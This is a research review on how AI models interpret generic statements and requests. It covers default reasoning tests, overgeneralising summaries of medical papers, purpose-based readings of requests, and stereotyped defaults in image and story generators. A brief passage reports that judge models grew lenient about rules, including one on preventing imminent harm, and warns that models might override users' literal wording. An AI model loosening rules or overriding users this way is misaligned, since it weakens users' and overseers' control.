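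Such large shifts may push a model into states it would never otherwise reach. In a second test, the researchers therefore swapped values between real sentences. For instance, they gave a sentence with a low accuracy rating the value from one with a high rating and left the rest of the model's internal state unchanged. Swapping in higher accuracy values rather than lower ones made a difference of up to 1.8 points, with a clear effect in five of the six models. For strikingness, the difference was never more than 0.07 points. This is good evidence that small models use something like a judgement of accuracy when they rate generics, and barely use danger. Nobody has run the same test on the larger models.

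### Reasoning from a generic

Accepting "birds fly" is useful only if a model can apply it to particular birds. Someone who learns that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this default reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on it, using twenty patterns of inference.

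Some patterns involve conflicting rules. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, we can't conclude whether Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. But if birds fly and penguins don't, the narrower rule takes precedence, so we shouldn't expect a penguin to fly. Other patterns test whether an exception for one thing affects conclusions about others. If heavy blocks are on the table, and A and B are heavy blocks but A isn't on the table, we can still reasonably conclude that B is. Each pattern had twenty examples with real categories and twenty with invented ones such as "zarpies". Models gave very similar answers to both sets, so their answers didn't come only from prior information about birds or Quakers.

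The table shows accuracy on the fifteen patterns about which experts agree, for some of the models. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 97% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 94% | 81% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78% | 96% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 58% | 51% |
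| Code Llama 34B | 6% | 69% |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among the models that scored above 75 per cent when they answered directly, although GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read a sample of the faulty reasoning and found that models treated exceptions as counterexamples, required strict logical proof, or rejected a generic because it might not be true of enough cases.

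The best models could draw the right conclusions but often misjudged how secure those conclusions were. "Birds fly" makes it reasonable to conclude that Tweety the bird flies, but doesn't prove it, as "All birds fly" would. On average, the 28 models correctly endorsed the reasonable conclusion in about 81 per cent of such examples and the proof from "all" in 75 per cent, but correctly denied that the generic proved the conclusion in only 25 per cent. Either they treated generics as universal claims, or they tended to answer "yes" to anything that looked like a sound argument.

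All 28 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The scores also measure agreement with experts, not with ordinary people. People often resist default conclusions about an individual that is already an exception to some other rule. Told that dogs are hairy and that Fido has three legs, an expert will still infer that Fido is hairy, while many other people hesitate. A perfect score would therefore make a model's reasoning less like most people's.

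### Turning findings into generics

Models also produce generics, including when they summarise texts that make narrower claims. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They called a conclusion generalised if it was a generic, described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "the treatment helps patients" is generalised, whereas "the treatment helped most patients in the trial" is restricted.

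The models' summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion as the original abstracts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the odds were 39 times as high as for the originals, while summaries from the three Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. The most common change in the models' summaries was from a quantified claim to a generic.

Asking for accuracy didn't make the models' summaries generalise less often. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 per cent contained a generalised conclusion. The next table shows how often three models' summaries of those abstracts contained one, depending on the instructions.

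| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Reducing the randomness of the output worked better. At the lowest setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at the setting that researchers believe ChatGPT uses.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models (odds ratio 4.85, 95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). But this comparison included only OpenAI models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models that had stayed closest to the abstracts. The study also didn't assess whether the evidence supported the broader conclusions. A conclusion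 that goes beyond the source can still be true, but it isn't what a user requests when asking for a summary.

Models may have this habit because they treat generic conclusions as safer than people do. Peters, Chin-Yee and others tested this in *Generics in science communication* by showing 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. They also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The conclusions appeared as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated them on five-point scales.

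After adjustment for wording, ChatGPT-5 rated the conclusions 0.25 points more generalisable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points more generalisable. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them 0.32 and 0.48 points less generalisable than laypeople did. The models differed more from laypeople on credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated 1.05 points higher and DeepSeek 0.69 points higher. The models also gave higher ratings than laypeople on the generics alone.

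The researchers also asked how best to report a significant result of medium size. 6 per cent of people chose the plain generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64 per cent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 per cent of the time, often because it was clear and direct. DeepSeek mostly agreed with people.

The high ratings may be justified, because the conclusions came from leading journals and DeepSeek often cited related research that most laypeople wouldn't know to support its ratings. Fifty chats with one model also aren't equivalent to fifty independent participants, because they all come from the same system. Still, a model that rates unqualified claims as clearer and more credible than most readers do may be prone to dropping qualifications.

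### From statements to requests

Of the four types of generic request, these results are most relevant to restating someone else's text, because the experiments measured how models handled a real request to summarise an article. The results suggest that a model should check its summary for missing quantities and limits, since an instruction to be accurate was not enough. They don't show how often models make the opposite mistake and turn "ticks carry Lyme disease" into a claim about most ticks.

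The experiments on acceptance are only partly relevant to questions about a kind, such as what to tell guests about sharks, because none of them asked models to choose which claims to mention. They suggest that a model will mostly offer claims it rates as accurate, and won't accept a claim just because it is alarming. But hundreds of claims about sharks are accurate, and the guests will hear only a few. Danger may matter much more in choosing among those claims than in judging them, because a rare danger can be worth mentioning to someone who is about to swim.

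They reveal even less about "Draw a lion", which asks for an instance rather than a judgement about the kind.

Default reasoning looks more relevant to "Archive newsletters", since the order works like a rule with possible exceptions. If the user asks to keep one newsletter, the model should still archive the others, just as it should still expect heavy block B to be on the table when block A isn't. The 28 models drew that conclusion about the blocks only 59 per cent of the time on average. The two cases differ, though, because block A's absence from the table is some evidence against the rule about heavy blocks, while a user who names one newsletter to keep has, if anything, confirmed that the rest can be archived.

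## What changes when the category term sits in a request?

Someone who reads "lions have manes" only has to decide whether to believe it, but responding to "draw a lion" means producing something, and it helps to know why the user wants it. A child's alphabet book and a chart of a typical pride need different lions. This suggests that a model should choose among the majority, characteristic and striking readings by working out what the request is for.

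That is an argument rather than a finding, because no published experiment seems to have tested how language models choose between the three readings in requests. Abassy and colleagues tested statements, and sent each question as a single message with no background instructions, so the models had no information about its purpose. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) is the closest work on requests. It has a model list up to five interpretations of a question and answer each one, but it deals with ambiguity in general. A simple, direct test would ask people and models for both the alphabet-book lion and the lions on the chart, and count how many of the lions have manes.

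### Ordinary words for ordinary things

An older idea doesn't rely on purposes. In 1981 the philosopher Jay Atlas and the linguist Stephen Levinson argued that hearers fill out a plain description with what they know about the normal case, and Levinson developed the idea in a 2000 book. Hearers told that Bill "stopped the car" assume he used the brake pedal. A roundabout description suggests an unusual case, so if they are told that he "caused the car to stop", they suspect something odder, such as the handbrake, because a speaker would have described an ordinary event in ordinary words. Speakers save effort by leaving out whatever their hearers will fill in correctly.

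But the principle doesn't settle which lion is ordinary. Most lions have no mane, because females and cubs outnumber adult males, yet most people picture a lion with one. In one of Levinson's own examples, hearers who learn that John said hello to "the secretary" tend to assume that the secretary is a woman. Even if that describes hearers fairly, it doesn't follow that the speaker meant a woman, or that the secretary in a story should be a woman.

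### When someone mentions the obvious

If leaving out a detail suggests the typical case, mentioning the detail might suggest that it isn't typical. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested this with 24 short stories about everyday routines. In one story, Susan tells a flatmate that John has just come back from the grocery store, and adds "He paid the cashier!" Readers rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and other readers did the same for the story without the remark. Three experiments, each with 700 people, differed only in how the speaker phrased the remark. The table gives the average ratings across all the stories.

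| Wording of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 |
| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 |

Susan's remark about the cashier made paying seem less usual for John, apparently because readers looked for a reason for her to mention it. A remark about something less predictable, such as buying apples, had no such effect. The remark about the cashier also had no such effect when the story had already explained that John was short of money and didn't usually pay.

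Many people don't draw the inference. In *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, Liu and Demberg (2026) analysed 1,056 responses from 193 people in an earlier study with similar stories. Half of the responses showed the inference, 43 per cent did not, and in the rest the reader had considered it and rejected it. The rate of inference varied from 15 to 71 per cent between stories.

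Emphasis seems to matter more than the detail itself. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested 575 people on very short dialogues about 450 everyday situations. When a speaker said that Anahita had thanked her boss, "and hey, guess what, she meant it!", readers tended to conclude that Anahita doesn't usually mean it. The effect was stronger for unflattering conclusions like this one. But when the speaker just added "She meant it", readers tended to think that she usually does, the opposite of what Kravtchenko and Demberg found. Chi and colleagues suggest that the longer stories in the earlier work, which described the characters' habits, may have primed readers to look for unusual behaviour.

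They also tried 28 combinations of language model and test method. After "guess what", people had come to see an ordinary event as less usual for the person involved, and an unusual event as more usual. Only six combinations reliably reproduced both patterns, and four of those used large models that reasoned before answering.

A similar inference occurs in requests. Bergey and Yurovsky (2021), in *Listeners use descriptive contrast to disambiguate novel referents*, analysed answers from 193 people who watched two aliens exchange invented fruit. One alien said either "Pass me the toma" or "Pass me the big toma", and participants then estimated what percentage of tomas were big. Others did the same for colour. Estimates were about 12 percentage points lower when the alien had mentioned the size or colour. The drop didn't reliably depend on whether the alien needed the adjective to tell two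 fruits apart.

A model should be careful about applying this to "draw a lion with a mane". Susan's remark about the cashier seems pointless unless John's paying is news, but a detail in a request for a picture is always useful because it rules out other pictures. The user may mention the mane because they don't trust the model to include it. The model should therefore draw the mane and conclude little about what the user thinks lions are like. Emphatic wording such as "and make sure it has a mane" is more informative, because it suggests that the user has already received a lion without one.

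A missing detail is also weaker evidence in a request to a model than in a conversation between friends. Friends can rely on each other to picture the same lion. A user who has never seen the model draw one doesn't know what details it will add, and so can't have accepted them.

### The question behind the words

In Sterken's example, whether "cats are black" is true depends on the question it answers. It must hold for cats generally if the question is "What are cats like?", but a few black cats are enough if the question is what colours cats come in.

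In *Generic Cognition*, Almotahari objects that many examples of this sort aren't generics. A petting zoo owner who tells visitors that "bears are tame" means all the bears in that zoo, not bears in general. This may be a good reason to leave the example out of a theory of generics, but when a visitor to the zoo asks a model whether bears are tame, the model still has to work out which bears the visitor means.

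Almotahari also accepts that the topic of conversation can change how a genuine generic is read. "French people eat horse meat" seems true in a conversation about what is characteristic of the French diet, but false in one about common unhealthy eating habits in France.

The purpose of a request guides how a model should read the category term, as the question does in a conversation. The next table shows how four purposes lead to different lions.

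| Request | Suitable reading | What the response should contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Draw a lion for an alphabet book" | Characteristic | One lion with a mane |
| "Draw the lions we'll probably see on safari" | Majority | Mostly females and young |
| "What should campers know about lions?" | Striking | The danger, how rare it is and what to do |
| "How many lions are in this photo?" | None of the three | Every lion, with or without a mane |

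A lion drawn for an alphabet book gets a mane because the child has to recognise it, and a mane distinguishes lions from other big cats. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, but a drawing of a duck needs no egg because a bill and webbed feet already identify it. The characteristic reading supplies candidate details, and the purpose of the request determines which to include. Counting the lions in a photo requires no idea of a typical lion, and a model that counted only the maned ones would get the answer wrong.

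A model can't give a good answer about what to tell guests about sharks without information about what the guests are about to do. If they are going to swim, a useful briefing would say that attacks are very rare but can be fatal, and pass on the local lifeguards' advice. Aquarium visitors would learn more from hearing that sharks have cartilage skeletons.

"Write a story about a nurse" differs from "Draw a lion", although both ask for one imaginary individual. Prasada's test for characteristic properties shows why. "It has a mane because it is a lion" sounds reasonable, but "she is a woman because she is a nurse" doesn't. On the characteristic reading, the nurse has patients to look after and probably works some night shifts, but could be of either sex. On the majority reading, the nurse would be a woman because most nurses are, but a story about one nurse isn't an estimate of what most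 nurses are like. The writer will usually have to pick a sex, if only to choose a pronoun, and needs a reason other than the word "nurse". The purpose of the story may provide one. For example, most of the nurses in a realistic novel about a London hospital in 1900 should be women, because most of them were.

### Rules and their exceptions

To carry out the request "Archive newsletters", the model has to decide what counts as a newsletter and which newsletters the user would want to leave unarchived, such as one that contains a ticket for tonight's concert. None of the three readings is enough to interpret the request, which is for neither a claim nor an example, and what most newsletters are like is irrelevant.

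Lawyers have argued about both problems for decades. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but its words don't settle whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. A working army truck put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule may not have wanted to keep it out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares Hart's problem with the one AI developers face when they write principles for models. It argues that even very vague principles, such as doing what is "good for humanity", can help models make better decisions.

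A model also can't work out a rule just from the cases the rule has covered so far. Sterken imagines a city where cabs must be yellow or pink, but all of them happen to be yellow. "Cabs are yellow" is true as advice to a visitor looking for a cab, but false as a statement of the regulation. Similarly, if every newsletter in today's inbox comes from a shop, the model shouldn't conclude that the user's request covers only newsletters from shops.

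*From Literal to Liberal* (2025) proposes a prompt for deciding when to make an exception. The model first identifies the user's goal and the explicit rule. It then classifies the rule as a hard constraint, such as a ban on sharing personal information, or a soft guideline, such as a budget of 50 dollars. If the rule and the goal conflict, it compares the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it. "Archive newsletters" would presumably count as a soft guideline whose goal is a tidier inbox. Leaving the message with the concert ticket in the inbox would do almost no harm, but archiving it might make the user miss the concert.

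The danger is that a model will start to treat soft rules as optional. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models judging whether someone had broken a rule were more lenient when the rule appeared among many others than when it appeared alone. Verdicts changed significantly for between 65 and 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the model. Many of the large shifts involved rules about style, such as "be warm", but the models also became more lenient about some of the most important rules, including one about preventing imminent harm.

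A model should therefore conclude that the user would spare a message only if it has a specific reason to, such as that the user opens the same newsletter every morning or still has to act on the message. It isn't enough that people's rules usually have exceptions.

### What members of a category are supposed to do

Some generics state a standard instead of describing what happens. "A teacher helps her students" could be a description, but a head teacher who says it to a lazy colleague means the colleague ought to help. The colleague can't refute it by pointing out that many teachers don't. Philosophers call such sentences normative generics.

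One explanation relies on what Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013) called dual character concepts. Leslie, in *Hillary Clinton Is the Only Man in the Obama Administration*, describes their example of a physics professor who clings to a theory against all the evidence. People can agree that the professor is a scientist in one sense but not in a deeper one. Someone with no training who always revises their beliefs to fit the evidence can be a scientist in the deeper sense only. "Bartender" doesn't normally have a deeper sense like this.

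Leslie concludes that nouns like "scientist" and "boy" have two related meanings, one for members of the category and one for those who live up to its ideals. This explains how someone can accept both "boys cry" and "boys don't cry". Cohen instead argues that normative generics have a different underlying structure and state that a rule is in effect. Leslie objects that this treats two very similar sentences as if they had almost nothing in common.

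The philosopher Samia Hesni argued in 2021 that the nouns don't need a second meaning, because listeners can work out the norm from the situation. One of Leslie's own stories fits this view. A bus driver at Rutgers University, stuck behind a cautious colleague, shouted that the colleague was "no bus driver", because bus drivers do whatever it takes to get students to class. "Bus driver" has no second meaning in ordinary use, yet everyone on board could understand the complaint. Leslie answers that the driver introduced an ideal on the spot by making clear what he thought bus drivers are for. That answer also relies heavily on the situation, so on either account a model has to consider who is speaking and why.

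Requests can also be about norms. A student nurse who asks "What does a nurse do when a patient refuses treatment?" wants to know the correct procedure, even if most nurses skip part of it. A researcher studying hospitals who asks the same question may want to know what nurses actually do.

Leslie points out that "a boy doesn't cry" works as a norm, whereas "a car has a radio" is an odd way to report what most cars have. The article is therefore a weak clue that a question about what "a nurse" does is about the norm. It is no help with "a story about a nurse", where it just introduces a character. When the purpose is unclear, the model can at least write "nurses are supposed to" or "nurses usually", so that the reader knows which claim it is making.

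### The argument step by step

The proposal is that the purpose of a request determines how it should be read. This depends on four premises, each open to a serious objection.

1. *The words of a generic request often leave more than one reading open.* A follower of Levinson could deny this, because a plain noun already calls for the normal case. But both the common maneless lion and the familiar maned one are normal in some sense, so Levinson's principle narrows the choice without making it.

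2. *A model can often tell what a request is for.* Many users type "draw a lion" and nothing else. A model that imagines a purpose for them may only be finding an excuse for the lion it would have drawn anyway. The type of request still provides some information, since people who want a picture of a lion nearly always want viewers to recognise the animal. Beyond that, the model may have to guess or ask.

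3. *The purpose favours one reading over the others.* Critics complain that Sterken's theory lets context justify almost any interpretation, and a vague enough purpose could do the same. The shark briefing also needs two readings at once, since it has to cover both the rare attack and the harmless majority. The premise is more plausible if it applies to each detail that the response must settle, and not to the request as a whole. It also needs purposes specific enough to rule something out, as "help a child recognise the animal" rules out a lioness seen from behind.

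4. *A model should adopt the reading that best serves the purpose.* Users sometimes mean exactly what they type, and a model that acts on its own theory of their goals could end up overriding them. The lenient judge models suggest that this risk is real. The purpose should therefore choose only among readings that the wording allows. It can settle which lion to draw, but it can't turn "archive all newsletters" into "archive most of them".

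## What do models fill in when a request leaves details open?

A picture of a doctor shows an apparent sex, age and skin colour unless the doctor faces away, while a sentence can leave out all three. A written story falls in between, because the writer needs a pronoun and probably a name but can leave out skin colour. If the user hasn't supplied the details needed, the model fills them in from its defaults.

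Models also add details that the request doesn't require. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) divide these additions into objects, attributes and relations. A model asked for "a horse" may add a rider, one asked for "a wedding cake" may always make it tall, white and tiered, and one asked for "a man and a dog" may put the dog on a leash. Kasaei and Rohban call all of these hallucinations because the prompt didn't mention them. The label fits the cake less well than the rider. The model could have left out the rider, but a cake in a picture needs some colour and shape, so any choice would be a hallucination by this definition. We would need to see many cakes, all of them white, before concluding that the model has a problem.

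### A 60 per cent majority shown every time

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in a profession are women, and that 100 users each ask for a picture of one member. A model that matches the real proportions will draw about 60 women and 40 men, while a model that always chooses the most common case will draw 100 women. A user who receives one picture of a woman can't tell which kind of model drew it.

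Choosing the most common case makes sense when the aim is to guess correctly about one unknown person. If 60 per cent of a group are women, someone who always guesses "woman" will be right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent for someone who randomly guesses "woman" 60 per cent of the time and "man" otherwise.

| Policy | Women in 100 pictures | Men in 100 pictures | Correct guesses about an unknown member |
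|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest case | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Real proportions | 60 | 40 | 52% |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A request for a picture of an imaginary person has no correct answer, so the advantage in the last column doesn't apply, but the pictures still leave out 40 per cent of the profession.

When a prompt names a job but not a sex, some image models almost always fill in the same one. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, had six freely downloadable models make 15,000 portraits of people in five hospital jobs, then sorted them by apparent sex. All 3,000 nurses were women, however the prompt was worded. Three of the models drew only men as surgeons, and two others drew men 92 and 97 per cent of the time. The sixth, FLUX.1-dev, made 77 per cent of its surgeons women, so the models don't all share one default. The sex of its surgeons also depended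 heavily on wording. When the prompt asked for a "beautiful portrait", 5 per cent were men, compared with 67 per cent for a "corporate portrait".

Matching real proportions is hard because the model has to choose at random. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites research by Gu and colleagues in which models were better at recognising probabilities than at sampling from them. A model could therefore identify the share of men in a profession as 40 per cent and still never draw a man. The model also usually handles each user's request separately, so it can't use earlier pictures to correct the balance.

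### Asking for the stereotype and against it

Naming the alternative should easily cancel a default, as "lioness" cancels the mane. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for stereotypes. They started from two collections of human-written sentence pairs recording mostly American stereotypes. A language model turned each pair into a scene with three prompts. For example, the neutral prompt "a mover helping with relocation" has a stereotype version with "a man mover" and an anti-stereotype version with "a woman mover".

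This produced 4,705 candidate scenes. Qwen-Image, an image model from Alibaba, drew three pictures for each prompt, and two other AI models rated how stereotypical each picture was. The researchers kept the 1,831 scenes for which at least one of these judges rated the neutral pictures closer to the stereotype pictures than to the anti-stereotype ones. A judge then labelled each picture as showing the stereotype, the opposite or neither. Of the neutral pictures, 52 per cent showed the stereotype, 5 per cent the opposite and 42 per cent neither. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often but found a similar imbalance, with 37 per cent showing the stereotype and 3.5 per cent the opposite.

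The 52 per cent comes from scenes the researchers selected for having a stereotyped default, so it doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary prompts. Only about a third of all the candidate scenes leaned towards the stereotype. Some scenes were also selected by chance. When Qwen-Image drew new pictures for 300 of the selected scenes, 61 per cent leaned the same way again. In a separate check of 300 candidates, a language model found a hint towards one side in 63 per cent of the neutral prompts, so in those scenes the image model may have been responding to context as well as relying on a default.

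The next table shows how often explicit requests succeeded, depending on how many of a scene's three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that succeeded | Anti-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| One or two | 398 | 81% | 53% | 12% |
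| All three | 765 | 97% | 54% | 31% |

The gap in success rates between stereotype and anti-stereotype requests grows with the strength of the default because stereotype requests succeed more often, not because anti-stereotype requests succeed less often. Part of this growth comes from the method. If all three neutral pictures show the stereotype, the model can evidently draw it and the judge can recognise it, whereas the scenes without a default include attributes that are hard to show, such as autism or sexual orientation.

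That doesn't explain the last column. When the default was strong, almost a third of the anti-stereotype requests produced the stereotype instead. For the woman mover, Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled. The gap was even larger for Stable Diffusion 3, an image model that wasn't used to select the scenes. Where its own default was strongest, 96 per cent of stereotype requests succeeded, compared with 38 per cent of anti-stereotype requests.

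Newer commercial models had similar defaults. On a scale from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical), neutral pictures averaged 3.49 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and 3.16 for Google's Nano Banana 2, compared with 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3. The two commercial models depicted what the prompt described at least 98 per cent of the time, so following prompts closely doesn't prevent stereotyped defaults. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 per cent of requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, and its average excludes them.

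The scores are more useful for comparing models than as absolute measurements. Another judge model, which was not used to build the test, gave scores about half as high on a subset of the scenes, but also ranked GPT Image 2 as the most stereotypical. Twelve student volunteers rated Qwen-Image's pictures for 100 scenes, and their scores were closer to those of the original judges. Their ratings averaged 3.17 for the neutral pictures, 3.78 for the stereotype pictures and 1.60 for the anti-stereotype ones.

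Dai and colleagues also tried to weaken Qwen-Image's defaults on neutral prompts. One method had a language model rewrite the prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. The other, called steering, shifted the model's internal numbers, as Abassy and colleagues had done, this time from a stereotypical text towards its opposite. A picture could lose its stereotype simply by showing a different scene, so they scored the results with

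S = 100 × the average of Y(1 − b/5)

where Y is 1 if the picture still shows the requested scene and 0 if it doesn't, and b is its stereotype score. A faithful picture with a stereotype score of 3 therefore earns 40 points, and an unfaithful picture earns none. Without any intervention, Qwen-Image scored 27.4. The table shows how many points three of the methods added, depending on what information they had about the stereotype.

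| Method | No information | Closest match in a database | The scene's own stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | −0.8 | +2.9 | +8.6 |
| Steering with the two attributes | not tested | +1.8 | +7.9 |
| Steering with the two explicit prompts | not tested | +0.5 | +9.5 |

Asking the rewriter for a less stereotypical picture had no effect unless the request also included the stereotype to avoid. The database search found the right stereotype for only 40 per cent of prompts. For a long-serving army commander, the database entry contrasted intimidating with kind. When that entry was removed, the closest match contrasted smart clothes with scruffy ones. The gains are also uncertain, because the judge that wasn't used to build the test also rated the pictures as less stereotypical, but its ratings showed no significant improvement in S.

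### Cars and hidden instructions

Defaults about people can affect pictures that contain no people. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) had five models draw eight kinds of object, including cars, laptops and sofas. Some prompts named only the object, while others added a group, as in "car for women". They measured how much each group's designs differed from those drawn with no group named, in features such as colour and shape, on a scale from 0 (the same mix of features) to 1 (no features in common).

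The plain objects were closest to those for middle-aged people (0.222) and White people (0.234), followed by men (0.266). They were furthest from those for women (0.295) and elderly people (0.302). Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral designs resemble those for middle-aged White men. But they tested age, sex and ethnicity separately, not in combined requests such as "a car for middle-aged white men". Men were the closest group for only two of the five models, and for one model the plain objects were closer to women's than to men's.

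These scores may also partly reflect how models interpret the extra words. "For women" suggests that something about the car should be special, just as Susan's remark about the cashier suggested that John doesn't usually pay. "For middle-aged people" suggests this much less strongly. In 27 per cent of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 pictures made with the added phrase shared some feature, such as the rose-gold colour of laptops for women.

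Some defaults come from instructions that the user never sees. Many recent image generators first pass the user's words through a language model, together with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such systems with four without a language model of this kind, using 1,024 prompts and ten pictures for each. The systems with a language model followed prompts better, but their pictures were more skewed in sex, age, ethnicity and appearance. Park and colleagues measured skew against an equal split, so a model that matched a real 60 per cent majority would also count as biased.

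The systems differed in other ways too, so this comparison can't show that the language model caused the extra skew. Other tests give more direct evidence. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the internal representations of neutral prompts such as "a botanist" had weaker associations with gender. They also turned these representations back into text and found far fewer gendered words without the system prompt. The people in this text matched the people in the finished pictures 64 per cent of the time. Some of these matches would happen by chance if both leaned towards men, but the results suggest that part of the skew arises before the system starts to draw.

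More detailed requests didn't solve the problem, because specifying one attribute made the others more skewed. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

### What models add to stories

The largest of these studies of text is *StereoTales* (2026), by Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues. They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Three language models then worked out the character's other attributes from the story.

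StereoTales looked for attributes that went together unusually often. It divided how common an attribute was among characters of one kind by how common it was among all characters, and kept statistically significant cases where this ratio was at least 2. The ratio is nearly the same as p/m in Tessler and Goodman's model, so it picks out what is distinctive of a group, even if few members have it. If 2 per cent of all characters but 6 per cent of rich ones were Jewish, the ratio would be 3, even though 94 per cent of the rich characters were not Jewish. StereoTales can therefore detect stereotypes that affect only a few stories, whereas IMPLICIT-Bench counts how often a model shows a particular stereotype.

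The search found 1,580 associations. Many were unremarkable, such as the link between being old and being retired. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated how harmful the associations were, and about 15 per cent of the associations counted as harmful stereotypes. Each model produced between 20 and 45 of these. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, and 12 linked Jewish characters to finance. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models produced no fewer harmful associations than smaller ones, although an instruction forbidding stereotypes tended to help.

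About half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. A link between rural living and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries, while the link between office support work and women appeared in all ten. The British panel may have missed stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, so the counts are probably too low.

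These results contrast with models' high scores on tests that ask about stereotypes directly. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, scores 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a well-known question-answering test for social bias. A model can recognise that the secretary's identity can't be determined from a question and still make the secretary a woman in a story, where it has to invent the character.

A default detail, such as a character's name, can be very common in models' stories without being common in the world. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3 per cent of the time on average, roughly as if each model were choosing from only 14 equally common names. Favourites such as Elara and Elias are not the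 most common names among real people. When the researchers banned the favourites, the models overused other names.

### Why are the defaults so uniform?

Skewed training data, such as pictures in which most of the nurses are women, is the most obvious possible cause. Both Choi's and Le Jeune's teams suggest causes of this kind, and similar data could explain why models from different companies share stereotypes, but neither team tested this explanation. Skewed data can't be the whole explanation, because a model that matched data in which 60 per cent of nurses were women would still draw men 40 per cent of the time.

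The skew could grow because people often leave out details they consider normal. As Levinson's principle predicts, they tend to write "a nurse" for a woman and "a male nurse" for a man. Suppose 60 of 100 photographs of nurses show women, all captioned "a nurse", while half of the 40 photographs of men are captioned "a male nurse". Women appear in 60 of the 80 photographs captioned simply "a nurse", so a model would learn that "a nurse" is a woman 75 per cent of the time. This argument is based on how people write, not on measurements of real training data.

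Preference training, the stage that uses people's ratings, could push the share further still. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. In their model, the rating of a reply is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability before preference training, where α measures the raters' taste for the typical. Training then raises the ratings while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. Among equally good replies, the result is

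new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, then γ is above 1, which makes common replies even more common. The table applies the formula to a choice between a female and a male nurse, starting from either the 60 per cent in the photographs or the 75 per cent in the plain captions.

| γ | Women, starting from 60% | Women, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
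| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 5 | 88% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 98% | almost 100% |

A modest majority can therefore become nearly universal even if no rater has any view about nurses. To test whether raters favour typical text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which language model the researchers used to measure predictability. These estimates can't go directly into the formula, because the researchers measured predictability per word or word piece rather than for the whole reply. Equally correct replies can also differ in quality, so some raters may have preferred the predictable ones because they were clearer.

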